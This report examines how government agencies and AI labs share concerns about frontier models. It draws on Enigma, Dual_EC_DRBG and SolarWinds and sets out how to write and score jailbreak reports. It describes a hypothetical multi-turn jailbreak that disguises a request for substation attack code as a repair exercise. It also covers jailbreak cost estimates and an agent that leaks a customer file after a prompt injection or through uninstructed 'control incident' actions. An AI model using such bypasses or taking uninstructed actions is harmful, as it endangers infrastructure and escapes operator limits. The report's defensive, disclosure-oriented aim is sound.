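# Sharing concerns about an AI system's trustworthiness between government agencies and AI labs

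## Who holds what knowledge about an AI system

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models of their time. A few companies, called labs, develop them, and governments test some of them because a model that helps a hospital find flaws in its software could also help a criminal exploit those flaws. People who use, test or oversee such a model sometimes suspect that it is insecure or unreliable, or that it behaves differently from what its developer says. A concern is a suspicion of this kind that someone has stated but that is not yet established. Government agencies and labs have difficulty sharing concerns because the facts that would settle them are spread across several organisations, and laws, contracts and institutional habits limit what each will tell the others.

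A model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. The lab trains the model by running it on huge amounts of data and adjusting the weights little by little until the output improves. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop the model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is a way of getting past them, and it may be as simple as putting a forbidden request inside a story. A jailbreak is called universal if it works across a wide range of harmful requests, and non-universal if it works only in specific circumstances.

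### One suspected bypass

Suppose a tester at a firm that supplies software to electricity companies is trying out a lab's model. She asks for code to attack a substation's controller, and the model refuses. She then presents the task as a repair exercise, spreads it over a dozen messages, and gets what looks like working attack code. She suspects anyone could bypass the safeguards.

She can't tell how serious this is. The code may not run, and the trick may fail on every other subject. The lab may have seen the trick months ago and left it unfixed because its monitoring closes accounts that use it within the hour. She also doesn't know whether any real attacker lacks this code, or whether a free model would have written it.

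The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading labs, divided the information it handles into vulnerabilities (such as jailbreaks), threats, and capabilities of concern (such as advanced hacking). This scheme appears in its slides for a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The substation case involves a possible vulnerability and a possible capability of concern, and its seriousness depends on what attackers are doing. No single organisation has good evidence on all three.

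The lab knows most about the flaw itself. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyers' summary of federal guidance from October 2026, lists the records that agencies want labs to keep after an incident. These include the weights, checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), network logs, rejected actions, and reasoning traces (the model's working as it does a task). An engineer with records like these can look for the layer that failed and check whether other customers have tried the same trick, which outsiders mostly can't do. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre for technology and security, contrasts frontier AI, where private companies hold critical information about capabilities, with earlier technologies that the US government helped to fund and develop.

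Labs see some hostile activity, and CSET gives the example of Microsoft working with OpenAI to monitor attacks. But intelligence agencies know more about what hostile states and criminal groups want and what they still can't do, and sharing some of that knowledge would reveal secret sources. The gap is clearest with weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, according to CSET, and government evaluators use classified datasets to judge chemical and biological risks. A lab's own staff may have no lawful way to find out whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct.

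Civilian government testers have methods and a basis for comparison. Much of their work is pre-deployment testing, which examines a model before its public release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Labs frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions shows what the model could do if every safeguard failed, which helps evaluators judge whether the substation code is dangerous. To find out whether the tester's trick gets past the public version's safeguards, they need to test the model as customers have it.

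Comparison matters because how much a bypass helps an attacker depends on what other models already provide. CAISI also evaluates open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download; NIST lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026. If an open-weight model writes the same attack code on request, the lab still has a flaw to fix, but the attacker has gained little from the bypass.

People who see a system fail in use also hold knowledge about it. The Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body, argued in slides for NIST that a model's behaviour takes shape in operation, through contact with real users, data and tools, so testing before release can't settle how it will behave. Tests can also miss mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that evaluators used to check whether an AI agent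 had booked the right flight, and would miss a serious mistake it made on the way. (An agent is a system that carries out a task in steps, with tools, under little supervision.) When an agent runs on a lab's servers, the evidence of such a mistake is split between the lab and the affected company. The co-founder of the security firm Mitiga pointed out in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the lab has the agent's own record of what it did, while the company has the audit logs of the systems it touched.

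Government agencies and AI companies occasionally pool their knowledge. On 2 December 2026, three US government bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries by frontier models that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reported that the agencies assessed the discoveries with the technology companies involved and concluded that they posed no immediate and widespread threat. Nobody outside the group can check that conclusion because the agencies didn't name the affected systems.

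### Security and reliability

A security failing involves an adversary who steals the weights, tampers with the training data or, as in the substation case, persuades the model to bypass its safeguards. A reliability failing can happen without one, such as when the system gives a wrong answer or an agent does something nobody asked for. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies, made much the same distinction between intentional failures, such as backdoors, and unintentional ones, such as user error and unauthorised decisions.

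The distinction affects who investigates a concern and what they look for. A security team can correctly report that nobody broke into a system that is still causing damage. Participants at a NIST workshop raised this problem, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported that NIST may split its incident guidance into one part for cybersecurity incidents and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

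In practice, it can be hard to tell a security failing from a control incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker prompted. If an agent emails a customer file to a stranger because it obeyed an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page, this is a security failing and falls outside the definition. If it sent the file without any such prompting, this may be a control incident. The company that lost the file sees the same email in both cases, and often only the agent's record, which the lab holds, shows which one happened. The Mitiga executive objects that the definition leaves out attacks that matter a great deal to affected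 companies. He has an interest here because his firm sells security services, but the gap he describes does follow from the wording.

### The bodies

| Body | Role | What it knows | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | Develop, test and sell models | Weights, logs, training history, known jailbreaks | Boards, investors, courts |
| CAISI | Tests models by voluntary agreement; industry's main contact in the US government | Test methods; comparisons across labs and countries | NIST, within the Commerce Department |
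| TRAINS Taskforce | Brings other US agencies into CAISI's testing | Its members' specialist knowledge | CAISI chairs it; members answer to their own agencies |
| Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) | Coordinates cyber policy from the White House | Agencies' plans and disagreements | The President |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Gathers signals intelligence; tests models' hacking ability | Attackers' aims and methods; classified test results | Defense Secretary; Director of National Intelligence |
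| National Nuclear Security Administration | Tests models for nuclear and radiological risk | Classified weapons knowledge | Energy Secretary |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Defends civilian federal networks; helps protect infrastructure | Reported attacks and weaknesses | Homeland Security Secretary |
| UK AISI | Tests models for the British government by agreement with labs | Test methods; results across labs | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
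| Private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Test models for labs and for the public | Specialist methods; results from labs that admit them | Their own boards; the terms each lab sets |

CAISI has had three names, which appear in documents of different dates. This report uses "CAISI" for all three. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* recounts that it began in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace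 "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The centre then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The federal government's use of "superintelligence" can mislead. Researchers use the term for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, but the order initially gave it the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The list of the centre's formal tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the 2025 list almost word for word, and the centre still leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as hacking and biological weapons. Associated Press put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre's place in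 the government is in dispute.

CAISI depends on other agencies for specialist knowledge, which it gets through a standing group called the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members, as of November 2024: the Defense Department (including NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

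NSA also has a role outside the taskforce. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order of 2 June 2026, several agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, and NSA's director decides, after consulting others, which models count as "covered frontier models". Labs may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. What NSA learns depends on the form of access. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) explains that "access" may mean using the model through a service the company controls, running a copy inside a government system, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. An agency that uses a company's service ordinarily sees the model's answers but not its weights. NSA also uses models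 as well as testing them. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reported that it was trying out Anthropic's Mythos model on the defences of US military networks and on weaknesses in foreign ones.

Private evaluators have the least secure position of these bodies. They can be highly skilled, but the Associated Press noted that the big labs can limit their access and do without their evaluations.

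### What keeps the knowledge apart

Say the tester reports her substation finding and three months later has heard nothing. From where she sits, every explanation looks alike.

One barrier is a silo, where nobody forbids or objects to sharing information but there is no address, form or meeting for doing so. Silos also occur within a single organisation. ExecutiveGov reported that, after two security assessments, CISA advised organisations to break down the internal silos that slow detection and response. The remedy is to create a channel for sharing. CSET's suggestions include a secure line for whistleblowers and a dedicated centre where labs and security agencies would exchange information.

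Classification rules can legally bar an agency from sharing what it knows with a lab, even when a good channel exists and both sides want to talk. An NSA analyst may not explain what makes the substation code dangerous to a lab engineer who has no clearance, unless someone with the authority releases the information or rewrites it at a lower classification level. The June order provides for sharing assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab may or may not learn how its own model did (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, complained in the same article that a lab can neither see nor contest the test.

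Secrecy can protect the people and methods that produce intelligence about attackers. It also keeps adversaries from seeing tests of dangerous hacking ability, which would show them what American officials look for. According to CSET, a government may also want to stay vague about new capabilities for a while so that policymakers have time to prepare. But CSET warns that too much secrecy creates mistrust abroad and keeps civil society from responding.

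Rivalry here means that an agency is unwilling to use an existing route for sharing concerns. In May 2026, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model* (2026) relayed a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models. NSA had belonged to the Commerce-led taskforce since 2024, so the lack of a route can't explain that dispute. In October, a White House official spoke of coordination problems with Commerce, according to a report by The Information relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Neither account shows that an agency withheld a particular concern, and I would not infer that one did.

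Having several agencies involved can be useful, because nuclear specialists and network defenders know different things and a second agency can catch the first one's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June order for letting the NSA's director both set the threshold for a covered model and decide which models meet it, with no outside check.

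Labs also face commercial barriers to sharing, the most familiar being trade secrets. A full answer to the tester might reveal how the lab trains its models or how its filters work, which would help competitors and anyone trying to bypass the filters. The June order is meant to address this concern with confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms for any model that a lab gives the government.

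Liability makes people careful about what they write down. National Law Review expects the new federal definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand the other's documents. It advises companies to put incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. A frank internal note about the substation bypass could become evidence against the lab. Labs may also suspend outside researchers' accounts or sue them, so CSET wants a safe harbour, a legal promise that protects people who test systems or share information under set conditions. The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for labs, warned governments against information-sharing schemes that trigger reporting duties by accident. The warning serves the labs' interests, but it is sensible, because a lab will ask fewer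 early questions if it expects each one to trigger a legal duty.

Competition law affects what labs can tell each other. It forbids competitors to coordinate on matters such as prices, and an exchange of sensitive business plans can count as evidence of coordination. A description of a jailbreak is very different from pricing information, but if the fix means delaying a release, and two labs discuss when each will release, their lawyers have reason to object.

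## Three earlier cases of suspicions that did not travel

Institutions ran into these barriers long before frontier AI, and some of the best-documented examples come from cryptography and network security. The German military investigated its main cipher machine during the Second World War. Cryptographers raised a doubt about a random-number generator in 2005, and an office of the US Justice Department reported suspicious activity around its network software in 2020. In each case the doubt reached an organisation responsible for the system but went little further, and people kept using the system for months or years.

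### Enigma

Enigma was a portable cipher machine that replaced each typed letter with another and changed the replacement at every keystroke. The sender and receiver had to set their machines to the same secret settings, called keys. The German navy adopted it in 1926 and the army soon followed, according to the historian R. A. Ratcliff in *Delusions of Intelligence* (2006). By the start of the war every branch of the military used it, and so did the police, the railway and the Nazi Party. The manufacturer advertised over 15 trillion possible substitutions for each letter. Nobody could try that many, but codebreakers don't need to if they find patterns that rule most of them out.

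British codebreakers at Bletchley Park found such patterns, and the Allies read a great deal of German traffic. Ratcliff found that the Germans ran numerous internal investigations into whether their ciphers had been broken, and each time certified them as secure. According to a Washington Times review of her book (2006), each inquiry concluded either that an enemy could read Enigma only by getting hold of the key settings, or that the information had come from spies.

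These explanations were appealing because the military could act on them. Changing the settings would make captured keys useless, and counterintelligence could hunt for a spy. Concluding that the machine was insecure would have meant replacing equipment across the armed forces in the middle of a war. The explanations were also hard to disprove, because a lost submarine looks much the same whether the enemy broke the cipher, stole the keys or bribed a clerk.

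The most specific warning came in August 1943, when an agent inside the US Navy reported that the Americans were reading signals encrypted on Enigma. The German U-boat command logged the report, but little followed, according to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), another review of Ratcliff. The machine stayed in service for about 21 more months, until Germany surrendered in May 1945. It took the British government's announcement in 1974 for Germany's wartime code makers to accept that the enemy had broken Enigma.

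Ratcliff blames both Germany's confidence in the machine and the way it organised its intelligence. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of *Delusions of Intelligence*, she argues that intelligence had a low priority for scarce resources, and that the agencies competed and became less and less willing to share even basic information. One of her chapters on the German agencies is titled "Of no mutual assistance". An investigator in such a system mostly sees his own service's losses. He can blame each one on a local accident, and he may never learn that another service has been explaining away similar losses.

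The Allies also had to keep secrets. If the Germans had learned how much Bletchley Park was reading, they could have changed their ciphers. Ratcliff's book describes how the Allies disguised the intelligence they drew from Enigma and closed leaks in their own communications. But they brought their codebreaking together at Bletchley Park before restricting who saw the results. The German agencies withheld information from one another, which made it harder for anyone to assemble the evidence.

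### Dual_EC_DRBG

The second case concerns NIST's reliance on the NSA. Encryption works only if nobody can guess the keys. Computers usually make keys with a pseudorandom generator, a calculation that starts from a secret number and produces digits that look random. Anyone who can predict those digits can work out the keys and read most of what they protect. In 2006, NIST published a standard containing four such generators. The NSA had contributed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG.

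The generator uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. A point on such a curve can be multiplied by a whole number to get another point. This is easy to do, but working back from the result to the number is practically impossible. In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number s, multiplies Q by s, and releases most of the result as its output. It then multiplies P by s and takes its next secret number from that result. An outsider who sees the output can't recover s, and so can't predict the next output.

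Now suppose that whoever chose the points picked a number d, made P by multiplying Q by d, and kept d. Then:

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

Anyone who knows d can take the output, fill in the few missing digits by trial and error, multiply by d, and obtain the generator's next secret number, which makes all later output predictable. Some number d connects any suitable pair of points, so its existence does not prove that anyone knows it. The generator is unsafe if somebody knows d, but nobody can tell whether somebody does by inspecting P and Q, both of which the NSA had supplied.

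People working on the standard saw the problem early. NIST and the NSA were both members of X9, an industry standards committee whose draft became the basis of NIST's standard. Researchers identified the potential back door in 2005, and NIST learned of it through the committee, according to Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist. He was one of seven outside experts whose assessments informed *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. In 2006 other researchers showed that the generator's output was slightly biased, like the rolls of a weighted die. NIST could have fixed this by discarding more of the output, but the NSA said the fix wasn't needed, and NIST accepted that. Researchers later discovered that the fix would also have closed the potential back door.

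NIST responded only weakly to the 2005 warning. The standard gave users a method for generating their own P and Q, but it recommended the NSA's points, and any product seeking NIST's validation had to include them. NIST staff told the outside experts that they had avoided larger changes because the Defense Department was already using the algorithm and because they thought a back door was unlikely.

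In 2007, the security writer Bruce Schneier publicly warned of the possible back door in a column for Wired, drawing on work by the cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers, and therefore had no plans to withdraw the algorithm. The critics had no realistic way to meet this standard of proof, because only someone who held d, or had documents from someone who did, could have supplied the evidence.

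A NIST employee later identified the mistake. The institute had asked, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. Answering the first question required knowing the NSA's secrets, but NIST could have answered the second from the published mathematics. As Felten pointed out, NIST could also have easily fixed the problem by holding a public ceremony to choose new points at random, which would have worked whether or not the suspicion was correct.

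In September 2013, the press reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG and reopened the standard for comment. In April 2014, NIST announced that it would remove the algorithm, according to Physics World. This was about nine years after the first warning in the committee.

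Felten judged that NIST had "deferred extensively to NSA". He explained that NIST's staff were short of time and that none of them was then an expert on elliptic curves, so they concentrated on the parts of the standard they understood. Some companies had also begun to build products on the committee's draft, which became an argument against departing from it. The visiting committee concluded that NIST may seek the NSA's advice but must be able to assess it and reject it when warranted, and it urged NIST to hire more specialists. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers and another of the experts, thought NIST's staff had been too hard on themselves, but he also wanted NIST to have enough expertise of its own.

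Nobody has published proof that the NSA held d. Felten called a back door "highly likely", while Steven Lipner of Microsoft, who also assessed the case, wrote that he knew of no confirmation of the Snowden allegations. The NSA had to clear its correspondence with NIST before the reviewers could see it, and it sent nobody to their main meeting.

The warnings had some effect outside the official process. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) noted that few people used the generator, because experts had long suspected it. An expert could choose one of the other three. Customers who relied on NIST's approval had less protection. More than 50 validated cryptographic modules included the algorithm. Some versions of BSAFE, RSA's toolkit for software developers, used it by default, so a company could depend on Dual_EC_DRBG without having chosen it.

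### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells a program called Orion that administrators use to monitor their networks. In February 2020, attackers began putting malicious code into a file that SolarWinds then shipped in its updates. The US government later identified the attackers as the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that customers could download the infected updates from late March to early June. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received one. The attackers exploited fewer than 100 of them, and an official counted nine federal agencies among the victims.

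One of those agencies, the Justice Department, had noticed suspicious activity connected with Orion in the spring of 2020. Its U.S. Trustee Program, which oversees bankruptcy cases, told SolarWinds about the activity that year, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). The timing comes from a lawsuit that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, later brought against SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown. The suit described a May 2020 attack on an unnamed US agency. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that Wired had identified the agency as the Justice Department.

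The Trustee Program had alerted SolarWinds, the organisation best placed to examine Orion, but SolarWinds couldn't find the root cause. SEC's *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown* alleges that in June 2020, while investigating an attack on a customer, Brown called it "very concerning" that the attacker might want to use Orion for larger attacks. If the allegation is accurate, someone at SolarWinds had a nearly correct explanation six months before the public heard of it.

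A second customer, the security firm Palo Alto Networks, also told SolarWinds about suspicious activity around Orion. According to the lawsuit, a cybersecurity firm, evidently the same one, was attacked in October. SolarWinds again failed to find the cause. It now had two separate reports about the same product, which were stronger evidence together than either was alone, while each customer probably knew of little more than its own incident.

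Another security firm, Mandiant, found the malicious code and told SolarWinds on 12 December. The next day, CISA issued an emergency directive requiring federal agencies to disconnect or power down affected copies of Orion. SolarWinds told investors about the attack on 14 December, and on 11 January 2021 it disclosed that it believed the two earlier customer incidents were related.

The delay harmed the Justice Department, which had raised the alarm. The department believes the attackers had access to staff email accounts from 7 May to 27 December 2020, according to CPS-VO's *Russians Tied To The SolarWinds Cyberattack Hacked Federal Prosecutors, DOJ Says*. In the four US attorneys' offices in New York, the attackers broke into 80 per cent of employees' Microsoft email accounts.

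According to GAO, a cybersecurity firm first discovered the campaign in November 2020, about six months after the Trustee Program's report. But the report described a symptom, and organisations tend to send out alerts about causes. In December, CISA could tell agencies which versions of Orion were dangerous. A warning in May could have included little more than the fact that one office had seen Orion misbehave, and agencies would have had to decide whether to switch off the tool they used to watch their networks.

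Sharing remained slow even after the attack was public and the agencies wanted to cooperate. CISA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence ran the response through a joint group, with support from the NSA. An official from the Director's office told GAO that it was difficult and time-consuming to pass information between law enforcement, companies and intelligence agencies, because they held it at different classification levels. A CISA official described similar trouble with data from law enforcement. Both wanted a shared channel other than email. Contracts could also stop the companies that run federal computer systems from telling CISA or the FBI what they saw there.

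The joint group worked well, according to officials from three of the four agencies. It met daily at first, and the FBI said the meetings helped it collaborate quickly with other agencies and get advice to victims. Officials also found that information from companies helped them judge the scale of the attack. When attackers exploited Microsoft's Exchange email software a few months later, the government made private companies formal partners in the response. These gains required regular meetings with the right people, but no change in the classification rules.

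GAO's findings on record-keeping show that delay also led to lost evidence. Some agencies kept network activity logs for 90 days, some for 180, and some kept none. When CISA issued its directive, 180 days of logs went back only to 16 June, after the infected updates had been removed from the download page. Even an agency with six months of logs had therefore lost its record of the weeks when it might have installed one. A warning in May could have included a request to preserve logs, even without explaining the cause. That request would have been much easier to justify than an order to shut Orion down.

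The National Security Council reviewed what went wrong in the response and recommended better sharing with companies and among agencies. But it marked the review for limited official use, so GAO could publish only a general description.

### Where hindsight misleads

All these doubts look obvious now because we know what happened. Historians and auditors study these cases because the systems failed, or very probably failed. When someone doubts a sound system, checks it and moves on, there is seldom an inquiry or a book. We therefore can't estimate from these cases what share of such doubts turn out to be right, and an agency that acted on every doubt might do more harm than good.

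According to an internal SolarWinds document from September 2020, quoted in the SEC's complaint, security issues were arriving faster than the engineers could resolve them. The customer reports that now stand out were among those issues. A judge also pointed to hindsight when he dismissed most of the SEC's fraud claims. According to SDNY Blog's *Judge Engelmayer: Securities Law Requiring Internal Accounting Controls Does Not Reach Cybersecurity*, he found that the claims about the company's statements after the attack relied on "hindsight and speculation", since the facts were still emerging when the company made them. He allowed claims about some of its earlier statements on security to proceed.

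One suspicion in cryptography did prove false. In the 1970s NIST consulted the NSA on the Data Encryption Standard, a widely used cipher, and the final version contained unexplained changes to components called S-boxes. People had reason to wonder whether the agency had planted a weakness, but Felten counts those changes as an improvement. The NSA also advocated a shorter key for the same cipher, which he says weakened it and made it obsolete sooner. Neither always trusting the agency nor always distrusting it would have been right in both cases, so NIST needed people who could judge each proposal on its merits.

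Other doubts are never resolved. The NSA also chose the starting values for the elliptic curves in NIST's standard for digital signatures, and some people fear that it picked curves with a hidden flaw. Felten knew of no evidence for this, but he couldn't rule it out. He recommended that NIST generate new curves in public. An institution can sometimes remove the grounds for a suspicion with modest effort, without finding out whether it was true.

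Enigma is the hardest case for the view that better sharing would have solved the problem. The 1943 warning reached the U-boat command, which had every reason to care about it, but little happened. Even if the German services had pooled their evidence, officers who were sure of the machine could still have blamed a well-placed spy for all of the leaks. Pooling might have weakened the other favourite explanation, captured keys, which expose only the networks that use them, and only until the settings change. Captured keys would have been a less plausible explanation for simultaneous leaks in several services. But someone would still have had to test the machine itself on the assumption that a clever enemy might have beaten it, and sharing evidence doesn't ensure that anyone is willing to draw such an unwelcome conclusion.

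The Allies shared this blindness. Dermot Turing's *The Enigma Traitors* (2024) examines why both sides used ciphers that they knew, or should have known, the enemy could break. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, both put far more effort into reading the other side's messages than into protecting their own. Centralising their codebreaking did not by itself make the Allies good at doubting their own systems.

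The lags in the table run from a dated warning to when the responsible institution accepted it or acted on it. Investigators of AI incidents can also measure detection lag (the time from an event to its discovery) and notification lag (the time from discovery to telling the affected party or the responsible authority). SolarWinds had apparently heard about the first customer's trouble by June 2020, so a short notification lag would not have shown how long the problem went on.

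| Case | Warning | Acceptance or action | Lag | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma | August 1943, logged by U-boat command | 1974, after Britain's announcement | About 31 years, with some 21 months of further wartime use | Confidence in the machine; plausible rival explanations; competing agencies |
| Dual_EC_DRBG, inside the committee | 2005 | September 2013, when NIST advised against its use | About 8 years | Deference to the NSA; no expert on elliptic curves at NIST; an algorithm already in use |
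| Dual_EC_DRBG, in public | 2007 | September 2013 | About 6 years | A demand for proof that only the holder of a secret could supply |
| SolarWinds, Justice Department | May 2020 | December 2020 | About 7 months | No root cause found; no wider alert based on a symptom |
| SolarWinds, Palo Alto Networks | October 2020 | December 2020 | About 2 months | No root cause found; an overloaded engineering team |

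## Writing down a suspicion and combining it with others

The first person to suspect a problem usually has only a symptom to report, as the Justice Department did with Orion. Whether anyone else can act on the report depends a good deal on how that person writes it. The reader may be a stranger who can't ask questions and must work out from the report alone whether the observation is repeatable, whether it matters, and whether someone else has already reported it.

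### What a report should contain

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by labs, cybersecurity organisations and public databases. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while a form from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had 53. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and, because local laws differ, where the user was. Most of the forms have a field for the model's name but either omit the other details or leave them to a free-text box.

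The reporter should state how they accessed the model as well as its name, because the same model may be available through the lab's website, its programming interface or another company's product. An engineer who tests the wrong version may find nothing and close the case. The reporter should also state which safeguards were on, since evaluators such as CAISI often work with versions that lack them.

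FLARE-AI is also the name of the free reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. Only 6 of up to 30 fields are compulsory, because reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted a full one. Security researchers who tried early versions on real flaws pointed out missing "unknown" options, which the team then added. These options help recipients, who can't tell from a blank whether the reporter didn't check or didn't think the question applied. The team hasn't yet measured whether the form produces more or better reports.

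The table shows a completed report for the substation tester from the first section, with invented details. It combines fields from that survey with the standards for severity and likelihood described below.

| Part of the report | What the tester writes | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Model A, November release, through the programming interface, from Ohio | The lab tests another version and finds nothing |
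| State of the safeguards | Public version, all filters on as far as she knows | Readers mistake a test without safeguards for a bypass |
| Test conditions | One fixed script of 12 messages; a new conversation each time; two accounts, neither closed | Nobody can repeat the test |
| Attempts and successes | 200 attempts, 12 successes; "success" means the code ran on a test controller | A lucky hit looks like a dependable method |
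| Comparison | The same script, 200 times, on Model B, an open-weight model | Nobody can tell what the bypass adds |
| Severity | The code could open circuit breakers; no known use | An urgent case waits in the queue |
| Likelihood | Likely that an outsider could repeat the bypass | Readers supply their own guess |
| Confidence | Moderate: one type of controller, no outside check | A hunch and a solid finding look alike |
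| Source | Her own test, with a reference number | Recipients count one test several times |
| Who already knows | Her employer and the lab; nothing public | The lab misjudges how long it has to fix the flaw |
| Restricted annex | Full script and code, for named recipients | The report is either useless to engineers or dangerous to circulate |

Of the 12 systems, only those run by Google and CERT, a centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws, include a question about whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to. Recipients told the researchers they need this information to decide what to handle first.

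The annex allows the rest of the report to be shared more widely. Everyone who handles the report needs to know that a story about repairs got attack code out of the model, but only the engineers who will reproduce the trick need its wording. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) suggest a similar division for the confidentiality agreements that labs ask testers to sign. The agreements would cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but testers could describe their work in general terms once the lab had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed. Intelligence agencies similarly put a tear line in classified reports and write the text below it for wider release.

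Some evidence shouldn't be included even in an annex. Possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime whatever the reason, so FLARE-AI doesn't accept such reports and tells people where to take them.

### What 12 successes in 200 attempts can show

The tester's success rate is 12 out of 200, or 6%. Another 200 attempts would probably give a somewhat different figure, and a confidence interval shows how far off the 6% might be. Wilson's formula, which works well for rates close to zero, is:

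(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.06), n is the number of attempts (200), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The centre is 6.83% and the margin is 3.36 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. If she repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals she calculated this way would contain the true rate.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Suppose she had made ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, and all 12 successes came from two of them. The trick would then work more than half the time on those two tasks and perhaps never on the other 18, so 6% would be wrong for both groups. The figure would also be misleading if she had tried 30 scripts and reported only the best.

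A bypass with a low success rate can still do harm, because an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, 50 of them at a 6% success rate give about a 95% chance of at least one success. At 3.5%, the bottom of the interval, the chance is still about 83%. The lab could stop an attacker by closing the account after a few tries, so she records how many accounts she used and whether the lab closed any.

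She needs Model B's results as well as the interval to judge whether the bypass matters to an attacker who has other models to choose from. If Model B writes working code in 90 of 200 attempts (45%, with an interval of about 38% to 52%), an attacker has little reason to use Model A, and its 12 successes are a minor finding. If Model B fails in all 200 attempts, its interval runs from zero to about 1.9%, well below Model A's. The bypass then probably offers something that Model B doesn't, at least to someone using this script, and the 12 successes may be a serious finding.

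Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because she wrote the script for Model A, and a different one might have worked on Model B. A better test would put equal effort into breaking each model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the testing organisation FAR.AI, does something similar by estimating the cost of developing a working attack. The cost varied more than a hundredfold across four models. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that worked in every domain tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to develop one.

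### Rating the severity

Labs have started to build this comparison into their severity ratings. Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks in July 2026, with five levels from "informational" to "critical". It adds up four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily an attacker could find it

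If the first score is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating. Otherwise, the total sets a rating that reviewers may raise but not lower.

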